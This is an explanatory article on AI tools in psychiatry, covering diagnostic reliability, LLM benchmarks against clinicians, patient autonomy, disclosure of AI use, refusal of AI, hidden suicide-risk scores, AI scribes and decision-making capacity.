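# Patient autonomy and human oversight in AI-supported psychiatric decisions

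## How psychiatric decisions are made and where AI enters

Psychiatrists diagnose mental disorders such as depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, choose which treatment to try first, judge how much danger a patient is in, and sometimes decide whether to treat someone who refuses. Artificial intelligence (AI) software has begun to draft visit notes, propose diagnoses and predict which drug will help. In the US state of Utah, it also renews prescriptions, including those for antidepressants. These uses raise questions about patient autonomy, which means that patients decide about their own care intentionally, with understanding and without controlling influence. They also raise questions about human oversight, because a clinician who signs off on the software's output may not be in a position to disagree with it.

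Psychiatrists rely mostly on an interview, whereas a cardiologist adjusting a blood pressure drug has a reading to go by. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Daniel Barron calls the cardiologist's method quantitative inquiry, because an instrument supplies the evidence, and the psychiatrist's method trained judgement, because the clinician both observes and interprets. The patient describes symptoms such as low mood, fears or voices. The clinician asks when they began and how long they last, observes the patient's speech, face and movement, and compares all this with the criteria in either the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM) or the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). Laboratory tests mainly help to exclude other causes, such as thyroid disease in a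 patient with low mood. Scientists have searched for decades for biomarkers, biological signs of mental illness that a test could detect, with little success, according to KFF Health News' *Psychiatrists’ Use of Biomarkers Could Open a New Window Into Mental Health*. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes a future manual that would have a place for biomarkers.

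A diagnosis also doesn't determine which treatment will work. *APA explores biomarkers' potential to reshape mental health diagnosis*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, cites a large study from the early 2000s in which about 30% of patients with depression recovered on the first treatment they tried. The rest try higher doses, other drugs, added drugs or psychotherapy in sequence, and each round takes weeks. This is why software that could predict the right drug at the start is appealing.

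### A consultation about depression

When nobody can predict which treatment will work best, the choice can reasonably rest on the patient's priorities. In shared decision-making, the clinician contributes clinical evidence, the patient contributes their values and experience, and they choose together. *Healthcare Professionals’ perspectives on AI-driven decision support in young adult mental health* (Auf, Nygren and colleagues, 2025) uses Makoul and Clayman's framework, which has nine essential steps.

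For example, a 35-year-old teacher might see a psychiatrist after two months of sleeping badly and enjoying nothing. To define the problem, she first asks about past episodes of mania, which would point to bipolar disorder and a different treatment, and then explains that this looks like depression. She presents the options: psychotherapy, an antidepressant, both, or waiting a few weeks. She also explains their pros and cons: he could start tablets quickly, but they may cause nausea or sexual problems, while therapy takes an hour a week and has a waiting list. Then she asks what matters to him, and learns that an earlier antidepressant ended his sex life and that he stopped taking it without telling anyone. She asks whether he could manage weekly appointments in term time, a step the framework calls self-efficacy. She waits until this point to recommend therapy together with a drug less likely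 to cause sexual problems. She checks his understanding by asking him to explain the plan back to her. They decide, or put the decision off for a week so that he can talk to his partner, and they arrange a follow-up.

The clinician made her recommendation after the patient had stated his preferences, and it depended on them. A tool that displays a recommended drug as soon as she opens the record would reverse that order.

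Auf and colleagues interviewed fifteen Swedish psychologists, nurses and social workers who see young adults, and asked what they wanted from AI. Their answers were mostly about four of the nine steps: defining the problem, patients' preferences, the professional's recommendation, and follow-up. They hardly mentioned setting out the options, weighing them or making the decision. One nurse worried about systems that work only from text, because a patient who is thinking of suicide may hint at it without writing it down. The interviews began in October 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the answers are based more on what people expected from AI than on experience with it.

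### What the tools produce and what they leave to people

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, ranking, alert or suggestion about a particular patient. Much of the AI in mental health care does less, producing only transcripts and notes. Many of these products use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can summarise notes, answer questions and propose diagnoses. NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026) reports that a psychologist at the American Psychological Association counted nearly 40 products for transcription and documentation. The clinician still makes every decision, but the next clinician will read the note and may miss whatever it omits. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) quotes Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at the US health system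 Kaiser Permanente, who has to correct the notes that its new software drafts. Boyer said that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say, and that the software struggles with this.

Other tools gather information before the visit. The UK company Limbic sells AI assistants for intake, and its founder told NPR that they operate across 63% of the National Health Service. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards* (2026) describes PhippsBot, a tool still in development that would collect information for the psychiatrist without giving advice.

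The software starts to make recommendations when it proposes a diagnosis. Here, a recommendation means any AI output that favours a diagnosis, a treatment or an action for a patient, including a ranked list. *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) describes one such tool at the research stage. Wang and Jiang built CapyEngine by linking an LLM to a database of DSM disorders and symptoms, and tested its usability with seven mental health professionals.

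Some AI tools bring treatment predictions into the consultation. Some of these only rank antidepressants. The psychiatrist Christoph Correll is helping to develop a broader tool, which he describes in *AI and the Future of Psychiatry* (Correll, 2026). It combines the patient's record with what the patient reports, proposes a diagnosis and offers two or three treatments. If essential information is missing, such as whether the patient has liver disease or has ever been manic, a guardrail blocks the recommendation and the system produces questions instead. The developers have clearance to sell it but cannot yet claim that it improves on usual care. Correll reports that, in data on 40,000 patients from the Mayo Clinic, patients did better when their clinicians had happened to choose what the system would now suggest. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because those clinicians may have been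 better in other ways, or their patients easier to treat. It would take a trial to separate these explanations from an effect of the system's advice.

A risk score is an estimated probability that a patient will suffer or cause a specified harm within a set period. Suicide-risk alerts are the best-known kind. The score does not include a recommended action, so someone has to decide how to respond.

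The most autonomous systems act without a clinician's prior approval. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company Doctronic has run AI prescription renewals in Utah since January 2026. The drugs covered include SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants (Medical Economics, 2026). Legion Health's pilot, which is specifically psychiatric, had not begun by 2 December 2026.

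So far, AI has changed paperwork more than any other part of psychiatric practice. "We're not seeing a lot of clinical use of AI today," the psychiatrist John Torous told NPR in April 2026. Torous blamed poor testing and cost, and said most small practices lack the staff and infrastructure to run AI systems.

### Measuring accuracy against other experts

Researchers can test a program that reads X-rays for fractures by checking its answers against a later scan. Most psychiatric diagnoses have no such check, so researchers compare psychiatric software's answers with psychiatrists' diagnoses, and psychiatrists often disagree with each other.

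Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, measured how often. They sent written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries, two cases each from a set of nine, and asked for a diagnosis from a list of 30. Two doctors with the same case in front of them agreed about 55% of the time. Some of that is luck: given how often the doctors used each diagnosis, two of them would coincide on 13% of cases by chance alone. Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic the researchers used, removes the luck by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

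(0.549 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131) = 0.48

Perfect agreement would give 1, and by the usual convention anything under 0.67 is poor. Years of experience made no significant difference. On the bipolar case, 94% of doctors gave the same diagnosis as the study's own experts, but on the three schizophrenia cases 37%, 43% and 54% did. In one of those three, more doctors chose obsessive–compulsive disorder than schizophrenia.

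This limits what any accuracy figure can mean. Software that perfectly imitated one of these doctors would match another only about half the time, so it would look mediocre. A panel that discusses each case until it agrees provides a steadier reference because individual members' quirks tend to drop out, but any mistake the whole panel shares remains. Boberg and colleagues call their reference diagnoses points of comparison and do not claim they are the truth. Even if a model agreed with every expert, that would show only that it diagnoses as they do, not whether the diagnosis predicts how the illness will go or which treatment will help.

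Tools that produce a probability instead of a label need a different measure, usually the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A clinician, however, needs to know what an individual patient's score means, and the AUC doesn't show that. Suppose a model with an AUC of 0.88 screens people with depression for unrecognised bipolar disorder, and a clinic sets the threshold so that the model flags 80% of the true cases and 20% of everyone else. If 50 of every 1,000 patients have bipolar disorder, the model flags 40 of them along with 190 others, so only about one flag in six is correct. In a specialist clinic where 300 of every 1,000 patients have it, the same settings produce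 240 correct flags and 140 false ones, so nearly two in three are correct, although the AUC is still 0.88. Halving every probability the model gives would also leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, even though each patient's estimate would be different. The AUC also doesn't reflect how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, or whether acting on a flag helps the patient.

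### Language models against clinicians

The recent comparisons of LLMs with psychiatrists mostly report accuracy, the share of answers that match the reference. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) examines the stage before diagnosis, when a clinician records which symptoms are present. The researchers filmed three interviews in which the same trained actor improvised a patient with depression, mania or schizophrenia. Three senior psychiatrists then agreed, for each interview, whether each of 100 symptoms on a standard German checklist was present, absent or impossible to assess. The researchers tested 108 clinicians and ten LLMs against that reference. The clinicians, most of them still in training, came from three German hospitals and watched the films, while the LLMs received only transcripts.

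OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, each matching the panel on 72% of items. The clinicians averaged 68%, and individual ratings ranged from 36% to 89%. Lenz and colleagues also paired the clinicians in a simulation. When a pair disagreed on an item, they settled it by choosing randomly between the two answers, using a board-certified psychiatrist's rating, or using GPT-5.1's rating.

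| Share of items matching the panel | Depression | Mania | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items: clinicians' average | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| All items: GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Disputed items: random choice | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Disputed items: board-certified psychiatrist | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Disputed items: GPT-5.1 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.1 did slightly better than the average junior clinician, but none of its leads was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing three interviews. They had also picked it as the best of ten models on the same three interviews, which inflates its results, and they describe the results as upper bounds. As a group, the clinicians did somewhat better than GPT-5.1. By the researchers' error counts, the most common clinician rating for each item was wrong on 69 of 300 items, while GPT-5.1 was wrong on 84.

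Of the 69 mistakes clinicians made as a group, 44 were marking a symptom present or absent when the panel thought the interview gave no basis for either. GPT-5.1 did this 33 times, but it also made the opposite mistake, declaring 37 items impossible to assess that the panel had rated. This is partly because a transcript does not show blunted emotion or restless movement. In the schizophrenia interview, the model got none of the nine symptoms right that depend on watching the patient. No clinician in the simulation saw the model's answer, so the simulation does not show whether real clinicians would take the advice, or take it only when it was right.

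*Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Raballo, Ravenda and Mira, 2025) tested nine LLMs on two written cases, one florid and one subtle. In an earlier study, only 33% of leading international psychiatrists had diagnosed both cases correctly. All six of the larger or commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini Flash 1.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral 8x22B) did so. Three small models (Phi-3.5-mini, Ministral-8B and Llama 3.2 3B) diagnosed the florid case correctly but mistook the subtle one for depression. Raballo and colleagues speak of expert-level precision, but two cases are little evidence for that. The cases had also been online since 2024, so some of the models may have been trained on them, a problem that Lenz and colleagues avoided by filming new interviews. Raballo also co-authored the earlier study, whose answers served as the reference.

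Developers have since replaced the leading models in both comparisons, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They have also replaced the models in the largest test on real patients, *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which ran GPT-4.0, GPT-3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus in January 2025. The study used the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients at six Chinese psychiatric centres, with the admitting doctor's diagnosis deleted. GPT-4.0's diagnosis exactly matched the discharge diagnosis in 71.7% of cases, and it did better with older patients than with adolescents. Newer models would probably score higher, but they would still be working from a psychiatrist's account of the patient, and that psychiatrist had already decided what to ask and which answers to write down.

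## Patient autonomy and informed consent to AI

Suppose a program read the record of the teacher with depression, worked out which antidepressant he would tolerate, and sent the prescription to his pharmacy before he had told the psychiatrist anything. Even if the program picked the drug he would have chosen, he would not have exercised autonomy, because he would not have made the decision.

### The three conditions

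Most medical ethicists start from the account of autonomy in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. It holds that patients choose autonomously when they act intentionally, understand what they are choosing, and are free from others' control. An act is either intentional or not, so a patient who signs a consent form thinking it is a receipt has not consented. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and a clinician has to judge whether the patient has enough of each for the particular decision.

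Autonomy is different from having options. A patient shown twelve antidepressants instead of two is no better placed to decide if they can't tell the twelve apart. A patient for whom only lithium is medically reasonable can still decide autonomously whether to take it.

It is less clear how much a patient must understand when AI is involved. *Psychiatric Advance Directives and Artificial Intelligence* applies the conditions to documents in which patients state, while well, how they want clinicians to treat them in a later crisis. It concludes that AI should not be used to draft these documents unless the patient can understand how the AI works, and that AI's involvement by definition affects the patient's freedom of action. Both claims look too strong. Few patients could explain how lithium works, and psychiatrists themselves are unsure, but patients can validly consent to it if they know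 its likely effects. An influence such as a good argument can also affect a choice without controlling it.

Critics of the standard account object that it focuses on one person making one decision and treats other people mainly as a danger. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several alternatives in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). On the relational view, people learn to form preferences and trust their own judgement through others, who can also wear that trust away. For example, a woman's family and doctors may have put her complaints down to her illness for twenty years. When an AI system suggests a drug and her psychiatrist explains it properly, she agrees at once, as she agrees to everything. She agrees intentionally, understands what she is agreeing to and is under no pressure, so the standard account's three conditions seem to hold. A relational theorist could say that she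 still isn't deciding for herself, because she doesn't think her own view counts. Other people can also help a patient decide. A depressed man who cannot weigh two drugs alone may manage it with a sister who remembers how he was on the last one.

Beauchamp and Childress can accept most of the relational account, since relationships help to explain how well people understand and how easily others control them. The harder disagreement is about the woman who agrees to everything. If her history is enough to discount her choice, a clinician has an excuse to overrule her when she says plainly what she wants. It seems safer to use the relational account to decide what support a patient needs than to decide whose consent counts. The effect of software then depends a good deal on how the clinic uses the time it saves. The software supports the woman's autonomy if her psychiatrist uses twenty minutes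 saved on typing to draw out what she thinks, but not if the clinic uses them to see another patient.

### When a ranked list controls a choice

Beauchamp and Childress divide influence into persuasion, manipulation and coercion. Persuasion means giving patients reasons they can weigh and accept on their merits, which leaves autonomy intact. Coercion means using a credible threat of serious harm that the patient cannot resist. Manipulation means steering people by means other than reasons or threats. In health care it mostly works through information. For example, a clinician might withhold or exaggerate a fact, or say that seven in ten people keep their sex drive on a drug because hearing that three in ten lose it would put the patient off.

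A screen might list three antidepressants with the top one in a green box. If it also shows why that drug came first, for example because the patient had severe nausea on another, and the psychiatrist talks this through with him, the list can be used to persuade him. If the patient takes the top drug because it is at the top, he has been influenced by something other than a reason. Whether this is manipulation depends partly on intent. A hospital that ranks drugs by price and labels the cheapest "recommended for you" is manipulating its patients, but a designer who added the box to make the screen easier to read is not, even though the patient may understand just as little.

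An AI system's ranked list of drugs cannot coerce a patient by itself, because it carries no threat, but the rules for using it can come closer to coercion. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, I. Glenn Cohen (2020) points out that a recommendation may be mere information or may work as a default that a doctor can reject only by recording the decision, consulting a colleague or going before a committee. An insurer might also pay only for the recommended treatment. These pressures mostly fall short of a threat to the patient, but they narrow the choice, and a patient who asks for the second drug on the list may meet a reluctant doctor without learning why. In psychiatry, a clinician who threatens to have a patient detained for refusing a drug is more plainly coercing the patient, wherever the drug ranks on the list.

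### The argument for disclosure

Patients can't take AI's influence on a recommendation into account if nobody has told them about it. The usual argument for telling them is based on informed consent. If clinicians must tell patients whatever is material to their choice, and AI's part in a recommendation is material, then clinicians must tell patients about it.

The first premise has wide support, but its meaning depends on who decides what is material. By Cohen's count, US states divide about evenly between requiring doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose and requiring them to disclose what a reasonable patient would find significant. The reasonable-doctor standard gives little guidance on a new technology, because doctors have not yet developed a custom of disclosure for it. Under either standard, clinicians need not mention what is immaterial. Cohen thinks this limit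 matters because patients who hear everything struggle to pick out the serious risks, and because a line on a form saying that the doctor consulted machine learning systems, among much else, would inform nobody.

*AI-Enhanced Healthcare* argues that disclosing only material facts is not enough. A fact that most patients would ignore may matter a great deal to one of them, and that patient may not think to ask about AI because they don't know it could be involved. On this view, honesty gives clinicians a reason to disclose their use of AI even where informed consent does not require it, and at the least rules out lying about it. Cohen thinks that a doctor who falsely denied using AI when a patient asked might be liable, although US case law does not generally require doctors to disclose its use unasked.

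Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Cohen observes that a doctor's recommendation already draws on half-remembered lectures, journal articles, what colleagues did during training and how the last thirty patients fared. Doctors do not list these influences, and a patient would find it odd if they did. If an AI system is one more such input, it is no more material than the others. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, extends the comparison to values. A textbook, like an AI system, may favour one goal of treatment over another, and nobody expects the doctor to say which textbook they used.

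Cohen also offers a competing comparison, to a substitute surgeon. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a New Jersey case, a patient agreed to an operation by one surgeon and another performed it, which violated the duty of informed consent. If an AI system resembles the second surgeon, failing to tell the patient about it looks much worse. Cohen finds the comparison stronger the more automatically a doctor adopts the AI's answer. It therefore fits a psychiatrist who copies a program's diagnosis into the record better than one who forms a view, checks it against the program and keeps it.

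A program also differs from a textbook in ways that don't depend on how readily the doctor defers to it. Justia's *Is informed consent necessary when artificial intelligence is used for patient care* (2024) holds that collaborating with an AI model is unlike referring to a journal article, and at least two reasons support this. First, the program uses the patient's record to produce a statement about that patient, which may be wrong in ways the patient could spot, whereas an article makes the same claims about everyone with depression. Second, other doctors can read the article and dispute its claims. A colleague's advice is closer to the program's output because it also concerns the particular patient, but a colleague can answer questions and carries professional responsibility. Doctors often mention that they have discussed a case with someone.

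An AI system's opacity is a weaker reason to tell patients about its use than it may seem. Cohen compares opaque AI to aspirin, which doctors prescribe without telling patients that they can't explain its mechanism. Good evidence that aspirin works is enough to justify this. Relying on a fortune-telling toy would be different, because the doctor would have neither an explanation nor evidence.

Hatherley has further objections to the second premise. One is that patients' preferences can't settle what is material. In a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but this would not oblige doctors to reveal their sexuality. Another is that people tend to distrust algorithms even when these outperform human judgement. Hatherley argues that this distrust is irrational, and that a reasonable patient would therefore not change course on hearing that AI had contributed. The first objection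 shows that a preference is not enough, but the source of a recommendation, unlike a doctor's sexuality, bears on whether the advice is good. The second holds only where the program really is better, and it is sensible for a patient to be wary of an untested tool. Benda, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, noted that two systematic reviews of clinical trials of predictive AI contained 89 articles, none of them on a mental health condition.

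Cohen recommends disclosure in two situations: when something restricts the doctor's freedom to disregard the AI, and when the doctor lacks good grounds for thinking it accurate. The second situation is common in psychiatry. The developers of Correll's system, for instance, cannot yet claim that it improves on usual care, so on Cohen's view a psychiatrist who follows it should tell the patient. The case for disclosure would be much weaker if a program had improved patients' outcomes in good trials and psychiatrists were free to ignore it. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, Cohen and Slottje (2024) look to shared decision-making for a way forward, which suggests telling patients about AI when explaining a recommendation rather than on a separate form.

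Hatherley's most practical worry still holds. If a tool is so unreliable that patients need a warning, the clinic should fix it or stop using it, and a signed disclosure may let the hospital and the developer pass the risk to the patient. Telling patients about a bad tool respects their autonomy but doesn't improve the tool. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, likewise want to separate what autonomy requires from what beneficence and justice require.

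Disclosure matters most when a tool may be biased. *Race in the Machine* argues that it is a form of racial injustice for law and ethics to leave people of colour unaware that their care is being managed by a technology that probably encodes past unequal treatment. Hatherley replies that doctors do not disclose their own implicit biases either. That is true, but a developer can measure how often a program errs for a given group, while few psychiatrists know their own error rates. If a clinic knows that a tool performs worse for patients from a particular group and uses it on them anyway, the error rate is highly material to their consent.

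### Refusing AI and contesting its diagnoses

Any patient with capacity can refuse an antidepressant for any reason, including that AI recommended it. In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a further right to have diagnosis and treatment planning done without AI. They give three reasons. First, doctors help patients work out and act on their own values, and AI may displace that help. Second, AI systems may be biased and opaque. Third, patients may have rational concerns about how medical AI will change society, for example that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis or that AI will come to control important institutions. In Hatherley's account of the argument, a concern counts as rational if the patient can give a consistent explanation of how the bad outcome might come about, in line with the scientific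 evidence and the judgement of informed people.

The right to refuse AI has a weak version, against diagnosis by AI alone, and a strong version, against any use of AI. Only the strong version matters for decision support, because a clinician always takes part. Hatherley thinks the argument for the strong version would also let patients refuse managed care, the cost-controlled system of many US insurers. Patients have long had rational concerns about managed care, but nobody thinks they can demand treatment outside it. The strong version could also be expensive. If AI becomes part of ordinary scanners and heart monitors, a hospital would have to keep a second set of equipment for patients who object, and the money would come from other patients' care. Ploug and Holm accept that in such cases patients may only have a right to ask for less AI.

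Patients who object to AI might also get worse care. Cohen remarks that patients have no plausible claim to diagnostic tests that medicine has replaced with better ones, and sees no reason to treat diagnosis without AI differently if AI produces better results. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026) takes the middle position that autonomy gives patients strong claims over their bodies and health information, but a weaker claim over the tools clinicians use to help them reason. On this view, the weight a refusal deserves depends on the patient's reason for it, such as wanting to keep records from an outside vendor or doubting that anyone has tested the model on people like them.

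These objections have less force in psychiatry than in radiology. Clinics already provide the alternative to a diagnostic program, an interview with a clinician, and there is little proof so far that patients who choose the interview do worse. Pillay (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians*, therefore asks clinicians to disclose every use of AI in treatment, let clients opt out and offer a human alternative where feasible. The phrase "where feasible" is a problem if a service has cut its waiting list by giving intake to an AI assistant, because seeing a clinician instead may mean months of delay, which is hardly an alternative for someone with severe depression. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026), which covers another specialty, adds the condition that refusal should not bring unjustified delay or inferior care.

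A patient may agree to a psychiatrist's use of AI and still think that its answer is wrong. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (2026) states that "consent is not contestability." In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), Ploug and Holm argue that to challenge a diagnosis effectively, a patient needs information about the data the system used, its possible biases, its performance, and how the system and the professionals divided the work. Suppose a program suggests bipolar disorder, and the patient learns that it relied on an old note of "elevated mood". She can explain that the note dates from the week her daughter was born without knowing how the model works. Because this information is less than a full explanation of the algorithm, it can be provided even when the system is opaque.

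Contesting a program's diagnosis is nevertheless harder in psychiatry. A patient who disputes a fracture can ask for another scan, while one who disputes a diagnosis of schizophrenia can ask for another psychiatrist, but psychiatrists often disagree about the same case, as Boberg and colleagues found. A second opinion therefore does not show whether the program was right, even if the two agree. The patient's account of what happened, as with the note about elevated mood, may be the best evidence available.

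### What patients say they want

Benda and colleagues surveyed 500 US adults in September 2022, 43% of whom said they had at some time been told they had a mental illness. Of all respondents, 73% thought it very important to know if AI had played a big role in their mental health diagnosis or treatment, and 51% if it had played a small role. In a scenario where a doctor's program recommends starting an antidepressant, 71% thought it very important that the doctor mention the program. (The paper's table gives 78%, but this is probably a copying error, because the four counts in that row are identical to those for participants' race.) If a program could not explain its diagnoses, 77% would be uncomfortable receiving one from it if it were right 90% of the time, and 58% if it were right 98% of the time.

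Patients in general medicine give similar answers. In *Patients’ views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a 2026 survey from Aachen, Germany, 81% of patients wanted to know when AI was used in diagnosis and 75% when it was used in treatment decisions.

The evidence on opting out is thinner, and little of it concerns AI in psychiatric care. Focus group participants in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to decline AI and to correct it when it was wrong. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (2026), members of hospital patient councils rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They gave 4.48 to telling all patients how AI is used but only 3.33 to the need for an opt-out. The sample was only 21 people, nearly all white and most with degrees. In *Exploring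 the Views of Young People*, 77% of 1,765 young people, some with a history of self-harm, strongly agreed that they should have the right to opt out of sharing mental health data. That question was about data for research, though, and someone might well withhold data from researchers but accept their own psychiatrist's use of AI.

These surveys do not prove the second premise of the disclosure argument, because none of them tested whether knowing about the AI would change people's decisions. A person can want to know something that would not affect their choice. Cohen describes an experiment that could test this by giving people the same recommendation with and without the information about AI, and seeing whether fewer accept it when they have the information. But the surveys do make it harder to defend nondisclosure on the grounds that patients expect it, since most people apparently do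 not think of a diagnostic program as they think of a textbook.

### A hidden risk score

A teenager sees a doctor about a sprained ankle. A program has analyzed her record and rated her at high risk of suicide. The doctor asks whether she has been having dark thoughts, as though he asks everyone, and she doesn't know about the program's rating. This example is adapted from a scenario that interviewers read to young patients and caregivers for *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*.

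The disclosure argument fits this case poorly, because no one has offered the patient a treatment to accept or refuse. The score has only led to a question, which she is free not to answer. Researchers have also run a trial of suicide alerts under a waiver of patients' consent. Many patients don't seem to mind the prediction itself. In *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, 42 of 62 patients interviewed reacted positively at first to the idea of predicting suicide risk from health records and insurance claims, and some assumed that health systems already did it. But an interviewer had openly described the practice to them, so their approval is no substitute for telling patients about it.

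The consequences of the score change the case. If a high score obliges the doctor to carry out a full assessment, the doctor can no longer disregard the program, which is one of Cohen's two situations for disclosure. If the score contributes to a decision to keep the girl in hospital, she needs to know about it to dispute it. Putica, Khanna and colleagues, in *Ethical decision-making for AI in mental health* (2025), warn that early interventions based on such scores may override the autonomy of patients who reject the program's predictions about them.

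The score may not stay secret anyway. US law now gives patients prompt access to their electronic records, and Benda and colleagues point out that a patient may see a risk score before anyone has discussed it with them. It would be reasonable for the clinic to announce publicly that it uses such predictions, and for the doctor to answer truthfully if the girl asks why he raised the subject and to tell her about the score himself once it affects what happens to her.

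### An AI note-taker

An AI scribe, which records the consultation and drafts the note, needs more consent than a diagnostic program, even though it recommends nothing. Recording affects the patient's control over their own words. The comparison with a textbook, which weighed against disclosure, does not apply to a scribe because a textbook does not record the patient. Refusal also causes the clinic little inconvenience, since the psychiatrist can type the note.

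An AI scribe is attractive mainly because it frees the psychiatrist to watch and listen. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) had eight psychiatrists in Dubai interview trained actors with and without a scribe. Both groups strongly preferred the consultations with the scribe. One actor, who played a patient with obsessive–compulsive disorder, found that psychiatrists were quicker to notice the picking at a dress when they weren't typing. But the actors had no secrets to protect, so their preference may not reflect how patients would feel about being recorded. The scribe's notes also contained fabricated details, and one described the patient's mood as euphoric when it was not. That error could suggest mania to the next reader, so a patient who agrees to the recording should know that the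 draft may contain errors and who will check it.

*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* cites an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente in California in which fewer than 0.5% of patients declined an AI scribe after standard notice, such as a sign or a spoken explanation. Nearly all patients may have been happy with the scribe, but the low refusal rate could also mean that they did not read the sign or did not want to annoy a doctor who asked them.

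Getting consent once, at the start of the visit, may also not be enough. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area, and 15 described introducing the scribe and getting consent as a demand on the consultation, especially when the subject was sensitive. Seven described patients whose willingness to disclose information depended on the scribe. A patient may agree to the recording of a conversation about sleep but not of what they say about an uncle ten minutes later. They can't consent to the second recording at the start of the visit because they may not yet know the subject will come up. The psychiatrist can offer to pause the scribe when the conversation turns to a sensitive subject.

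### A patient who fears machines

A man with psychosis believes that a machine is listening to his thoughts and passing them to the police. His psychiatrist uses an AI scribe, and the hospital's software calculates risk scores from every patient's record. Telling him about these tools may frighten him, feed the delusion and drive him away from treatment. Not telling him avoids this at first, but if he finds out later, he will learn that a machine was listening and that his doctor hid it. There is little evidence on how such patients react, so whether to tell him has to be argued from the conditions of autonomy.

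The simplest answer is to leave the scribe switched off, since nothing then needs hiding and the patient loses nothing he needs. If the psychiatrist wants to use it and the patient objects, the objection should stand even if it comes from the delusion. Ploug and Holm's appeal to rational concerns would not protect him, because informed people would not share his explanation. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* offers a better approach, which is to consider the interest a refusal protects. He has the same interest as anyone else in who hears his words, and a hospital would honour that interest in a patient who gave a better reason. Whether he has the capacity to refuse treatment is a much weightier question, and his objection to the scribe need not raise it.

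The risk score is a harder case because the psychiatrist can't turn it off for one patient. Medical ethics recognises a narrow exception, therapeutic privilege, under which a doctor may hold back information that would itself seriously harm the patient. That might justify waiting to tell him about the score until he is less frightened. It would not justify telling him that the hospital has no such software, and it would lapse as he recovered. The relational account is useful here because it draws attention to who is with him when he is told. A nurse he has known for years, or his brother, could explain that the software reads his hospital record but does not hear his thoughts. He may find that reassurance easier to believe from someone who has also acknowledged that the software reads his record.

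## Decision-making capacity, risk scores and compulsory care

The man who believes a machine is listening to his thoughts may also refuse an antipsychotic drug. In general medicine, clinicians would have to respect his refusal if he had decision-making capacity. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso proposed in 1988 that capacity consists of four abilities: expressing a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating how it applies to oneself, and reasoning about the options. Clinicians and courts in many countries still use versions of this list.

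### The four abilities

The man's psychiatrist would assess him by explaining the drug and then asking him about it. He can express a choice if he gives an answer and keeps to it long enough for someone to act on it. He understands if he can say in his own words what the drug is for, what its common side effects are and what may happen without it. Appreciation is more demanding because he has to apply those facts to himself. He might explain correctly that antipsychotics relieve delusions but say this has nothing to do with him because the police really are listening. To show reasoning, he has to compare the options in light of what he cares about. If he says the last antipsychotic left him too drowsy to drive his taxi, he has reasoned, even if the psychiatrist thinks treating the psychosis matters more than the job.

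Appreciation is the hardest of these abilities to judge in psychiatry. A patient who rejects a diagnosis may be right, so the psychiatrist has to find out why he rejects it. If he attributes his symptoms to four nights without sleep and says he has felt better since, she can examine that explanation. If he refuses the tablets because he believes they contain a police transmitter, his refusal rests on a delusion.

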